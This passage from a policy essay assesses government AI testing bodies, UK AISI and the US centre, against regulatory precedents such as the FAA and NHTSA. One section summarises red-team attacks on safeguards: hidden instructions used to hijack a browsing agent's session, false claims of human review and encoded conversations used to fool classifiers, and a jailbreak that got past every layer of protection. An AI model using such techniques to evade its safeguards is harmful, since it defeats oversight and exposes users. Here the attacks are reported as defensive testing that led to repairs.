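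The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved the aircraft, but American law lets the agency delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees, who act on the FAA's behalf. A House committee that investigated the crashes published an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39 per cent of these employees who responded said they had experienced undue pressure.

Boeing also made the system much more powerful late in the design without key FAA officials knowing. In a settlement with prosecutors in January 2021, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about the change. The FAA could legally have refused approval, but it did not have the information it needed to do so.

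Delegation can work. The FAA has relied on it for decades, and no American passenger airline had a major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025. After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes overseas, Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf. Under the White House Accord, AI companies will have internal teams that verify their controls, but no government agency will approve the members. A developer could also change a model late in training, after the verifier has seen an earlier version, so a law should require developers to report such changes.

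### Crash research and stability control

In the car industry, researchers can trace a fall in deaths back to public research. Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid. Private companies invented it, and Bosch and Mercedes-Benz brought it to market in 1995.

In 2004 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, compared crash records for models built before and after manufacturers added electronic stability control. Single-vehicle crashes were about 35 per cent less common for cars with the system and 67 per cent less common for sport utility vehicles with it.

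The agency's engineers then designed a test in which a machine turns the steering wheel sharply one way and then the other while the car travels at 80 kilometres an hour. One second after the manoeuvre, the car must be rotating at no more than 35 per cent of its peak rate. In 2007 NHTSA made the system compulsory for all new cars and light trucks by the 2012 model year and included the test in the standard.

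NHTSA expected stability control to save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year once every vehicle had it. Manufacturers already planned to fit it to 71 per cent of new vehicles, so the agency credited the standard with only about 1,500 to 2,500 of those lives. NHTSA later estimated that stability control had saved 1,949 people in 2015, when many older cars still lacked it. That figure includes people saved in cars whose makers would have fitted it anyway.

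NHTSA knew from real crashes that the system worked before it wrote the test. AI testers have to write tests before they have such evidence, because they can measure whether a filter resists an expert but have no record of attacks that filters prevented. Public research could still provide this evidence for ordinary misuse, such as fraud, where police and banks can count the cases.

### Does AI meet the conditions?

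The schemes that worked tended to have penalties, independent checks and measurable harm. AI developers face serious penalties only in some places. The European Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model, which is comparable to closing a power station, while American state laws rely on fines that are small for the largest developers. Nuclear power also suggests that a strong regulator can make an industry's self-regulatory body more effective, so supporters of company frameworks have a reason to want a strong regulator.

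Auditors' independence depends on how the audit system is designed, and legislators could copy most of the Gujarat treatment immediately. Merlin Stein and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), compared auditing in nine industries to decide who should audit advanced AI. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most sensitive audits, which require access to a model's inner workings, because the risks are high and the information is secret. Private auditors could check governance and security under public oversight. They estimate, by analogy with nuclear safety and medicines, that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees. UK AISI is approaching that scale, but the US centre is far below it.

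AI lags furthest behind the other industries in measuring harm, but a regulator can measure whether auditors tell the truth, as the Gujarat researchers did before they looked at pollution. It could randomly choose which model releases receive a second test and count how often the two results differ. Because developers release many models a year, this would produce usable data much sooner than waiting for disasters.

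Some researchers reject the comparisons, particularly with drugs. Carpenter and Carson Ezell argue in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier models poorly, because the product is hard to define, nobody can put reliable probabilities on the harms, and many different companies and users shape what a model does after release. Their criticism carries weight because Carpenter has spent much of his career studying the FDA. They leave open the possibility that better tests and experience with lighter rules could make approval more workable.

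Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), arguing that nobody can judge a model's safety without knowing its use. A model that writes a persuasive email, for example, has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. This is a good argument against a single certificate of safety, though it is weaker for abilities that few users legitimately need, such as designing a pathogen. It also leaves most of the case for honest auditing intact, because an auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it reported and described the results accurately, however customers later use the model.

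## Has government testing and research changed what happens?

California's factory inspectors could show that injuries fell after their visits. Government testers of AI have no comparable data on harm, but their work may have led to changes that are easier to observe, such as a developer repairing a safeguard, ministers making a different decision, or other researchers adopting a state-funded tool or method.

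### Faults that developers repaired

In 2025, UK AISI and the US centre attacked OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards with the companies' consent. According to UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, both companies gave the testers non-public tools and details of how the safeguards worked. With that help, testers can find weaknesses that might take an outsider far longer to discover.

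Both companies described the results in September 2025. OpenAI reported that the US centre had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a web browser and other software for a user. An attacker who combined them with hidden instructions could take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on websites the user was logged in to. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on its safeguards against biological misuse. Some led to software repairs, and others to stricter enforcement or better training for the classifiers, the programs that flag dangerous exchanges.

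Anthropic reported that the government testers had fooled its classifiers by inserting false claims that a person had reviewed the content. The company patched that weakness. The testers also encoded harmful conversations to get them past the classifiers, and Anthropic redesigned its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. The redesign is better evidence of the testers' influence than the patch, because it should also stop related attacks that nobody had yet reported.

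The system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, partly confirm this picture. According to OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5, UK AISI found a jailbreak that got past every layer of protection. OpenAI was still patching it when it published the card. Transformer reports that the 2026 cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from the US centre. The cards may understate the US centre's work, since developers choose what goes into them and the US government had restricted what the centre could publish.

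A card also rarely shows whether a repair kept working. The rise in UK AISI's jailbreak times from minutes to several hours is indirect evidence that developers' work on safeguards had an effect, but it does not show which repairs UK AISI prompted and which the companies would have made anyway. The newer six-hour figure is for hacking advice, so it does not extend that trend.

### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

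The US government intervened in the release of three leading models in June 2026. It first imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* describes the controls as a ban on releasing the models to any foreign national. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* that the company switched both models off for all customers, including Americans.

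Two weeks later, OpenAI said it would limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of "trusted partners" at the government's request. Both companies had widened access again by 20 July, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Kényes pillanatban érte veszteség az Egyesült Államokat* (2026). The government published no test results to explain the restrictions or their end, so outsiders cannot tell whether the models had become safer in the meantime.

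The US centre apparently tested Anthropic's model a few days before the company took it offline. The centre's director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities and held technical meetings with the company and administration officials. But Transformer concludes that the centre's evaluations had little influence. The Commerce Department, which the centre is part of, formally made the decision, but in Transformer's account the outcome depended on a struggle among people close to the president, including David Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Transformer also describes the centre as peripheral to the decisions on GPT-5.6.

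There is some evidence that officials and companies valued the centre more than this suggests. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, describes it as the government's main body for testing models before release. OpenAI had urged the administration to preserve the centre's power. The June executive order upset some officials because they thought it gave a new group work the centre was already doing. Transformer itself notes that the centre was expected to have a "crucial" role in the voluntary testing framework.

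None of these accounts identifies a test result that changed a decision. Fall's meetings may have influenced officials who did not say so, or may only have confirmed what they already believed. On the public evidence, the US government restricted three models partly because of their abilities, but its own testers' measurements do not seem to have been decisive.

In July the administration announced Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the June order had called for. Portfolio reports that the plan let the White House decide which companies could use the most advanced models, and that the centre was not among the agencies named.

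### Limits on the US centre

The White House removed the centre's director, Collin Burns, in April, which some officials attributed to its feud with Anthropic. In May, White House officials told the centre to take down its announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI while they finished the executive order.

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told the centre in June to stop publishing model assessments while agencies put President Trump's 2 June executive order into effect. The Hindustan Times article dates the instruction to about a week after Trump signed the order, although some accounts seem to place it in August. Congress began asking about the halt in August, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. The centre had still not resumed publishing in early November, three months after the White House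 declared the testing framework complete.

Some public work continued after the halt. In July the centre's parent agency, NIST, opened a platform that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). In October the centre helped to release the DualChem chemistry benchmark and the practices for control incidents. The public can therefore still read the centre's methods and advice, but not its assessments of particular models, which would be more useful to a hospital choosing a system but would also embarrass developers more.

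Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November staff were also informally reporting to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about this. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, argued that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that required secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. This secrecy also prevents the public from seeing when officials ignore a worrying result.

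### A letter to the British prime minister

UK AISI has no more legal power than the US centre, but its advice has recently reached the prime minister. Its letter to Andy Burnham was dated 29 November (AI Security Institute, 2026). Downing Street published it the next day, and Burnham quoted it to a committee of senior MPs that afternoon. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

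The institute's measurements formed part of the case. IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the institute had found the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and later that the doubling time had fallen below five months. Over a year, task length would grow almost threefold at the older rate and more than fivefold at the newer one. The conclusion that oversight will fall behind also depends on how quickly safety methods improve, which is much harder to measure.

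Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* adds that UK AISI will publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and that Britain will offer the institute's expertise to other countries.

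Other events also pushed Burnham in the same direction. He had spoken to Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on 28 November, the day before the date on the letter. A cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline the previous week, and Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools. In The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, the journalist Tom Ough credits both the attack and the letter with getting Burnham "truly exercised" about AI.

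Burnham quoted the letter, so it clearly supplied some of his reasons. Its effect on his decisions is less certain, and those decisions do not yet bind any developer. On the same day, Amodei said Anthropic would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. No public evidence connects the delay to Burnham's telephone call.

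Personal access may help explain why the British institute has had more influence than the American one. The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and Transformer describes the institute as working closely with the National Cyber Security Centre. Its budget is also much larger than the American institute's. These advantages depend on the government of the day, and a new prime minister could appoint another adviser.

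### Should UK AISI have legal powers?

The weakness of voluntary access became clear in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Earlier that month, Anthropic had already declined to submit the latest version of Mythos without giving a reason, as Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. UK AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

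The administration then reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The interruption lasted 17 days, in which UK AISI could have completed a round of automated tests. By 12 October, UK AISI had resumed work and was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

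In a speech about the government's plans that day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, compared the present with 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate because earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little without enforcement (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). He used the comparison to argue for expert institutions as well as laws, and promised to "legislate wherever necessary". But it also weakens the government's position, because the factory inspectors could enter a mill without its owner's permission and punish violations, while UK AISI can do neither.

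Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, told IT Pro (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*) that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers. Even the proposed duty to report incidents might apply only to the operators of essential services that suffered an attack, and not to the AI company whose model carried it out.

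UK AISI could respond to uncertain access by depending on it less. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, suggest that the institute should help British testing firms to grow, set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and research neglected problems such as how to trace an AI agent's actions. These measures would be useful whether or not American companies cooperated, but without access, ministers would still not know what an unreleased model could do.

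MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee preferred new law. Their report, *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, lists the lack of statutory access to models among ten gaps in British safeguards. They want a bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from UK AISI. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause dangerous training, block a release and suspend a service. Ministers would decide which risks were acceptable, and UK AISI would give them technical evidence.

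Keeping the regulator separate could help developers stay candid with UK AISI, but only if the law limits what UK AISI may pass on. The law could, for example, let UK AISI keep faults confidential for a fixed repair period, with an exception for immediate danger.

A British power would also be limited because most leading developers are based in the United States or China, beyond the direct reach of British law. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but in September that would have left OpenAI and Anthropic to choose between British law and a request from the White House. They might have delayed the British release. A legal right to access is still worth having, because it would bind companies that refuse for commercial reasons. It would do much less against another government, so Britain would also need an agreement with Washington.

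### What other researchers have used

Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software, has the clearest record of use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. In January 2026 METR moved its tests to Inspect from Vivaria, which it had built itself. This is more persuasive than a count of downloads because METR already had a working alternative. Without Inspect, METR would probably have continued testing with Vivaria, so the public benefit is mainly saved effort and results that other teams can reproduce more easily.

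Other researchers have also adopted tests that UK AISI helped to write. AgentHarm, which its staff created with the security company Gray Swan, tests whether an AI agent will carry out harmful requests such as ordering a forged passport. It passed peer review for a leading machine learning conference in 2025. xAI reported Grok 4's results on it that August, though a company can report a score without changing its model.

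Peer-reviewed papers are better evidence of the quality of research than of its use. In December 2025 *Science* published a study by UK AISI staff and university colleagues in which nearly 77,000 British people discussed politics with chatbots. Special training made the chatbots much more persuasive but also made their claims less accurate. A regulator worried about manipulation could use that finding, though there is no public sign that one has.

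It is too early to judge the grants from UK AISI's Alignment Project, which chose its first projects only in February 2026. Research groups often need more than ten months to hire staff, run experiments and publish. A fair assessment in two or three years would have to check whether developers or testers had adopted any of the resulting methods, since nearly every funded group will produce papers.

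### Would developers have found the faults anyway?

OpenAI and Anthropic have their own red teams, hire outside testers and pay people who report flaws, so they would have learned of some of the faults even without government testers. How much UK AISI achieves by finding a fault depends on how soon the company would have found it and whether criminals would have found it first.

The developer and UK AISI could estimate the difference by testing the same version of a model without seeing each other's results. Suppose Calder's team finds 40 faults in a filter and UK AISI finds 20, with 15 on both lists. UK AISI has then found five faults that Calder's team missed. The overlap can also be used to estimate roughly how many faults both teams missed. Calder's team found 15 of UK AISI's 20 faults, or 75 per cent, so if the two teams searched independently, its 40 faults are about 75 per cent of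 the total. The total would then be about 53, including about eight that neither team found. The true number is probably higher, because both teams are likely to notice the easy faults and miss the difficult ones.

This would require both sides to record when they found each fault and give their lists to a third party before comparing them. Developers already keep much of this information but do not publish it. The published total of vulnerabilities is no substitute for these records, because 60 faults that Calder had already found would matter less than one it had missed.

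A stronger test would use random selection, as the workplace inspection studies did. For each new model, UK AISI could examine the safeguards in half of the risk areas, chosen by lottery, and a different team could later try to break the safeguards in all of them. If the safeguards lasted longer in the areas UK AISI had examined, its work was probably the reason. The comparison would miss some of the benefit if a developer applied the lessons from one area to the others, as Anthropic did when it redesigned its safeguards. The lottery would also leave some dangerous areas unexamined, so UK AISI should always examine the most serious risks and leave them out of the lottery.

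The September interruption cannot serve as such an experiment. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra but not the latest Mythos, and the two models come from different companies with different safeguards, so any difference in later misuse could have many causes.

The missing data on government decisions are what advice officials received and when. Burnham's office published UK AISI's letter, so historians can compare it with earlier drafts of his policy if those are ever released. In the United States, the administration declined to hand over key documents on its testing framework despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A law could require the government to publish, after a year or two, what its testers reported about each restricted model and what officials then did.
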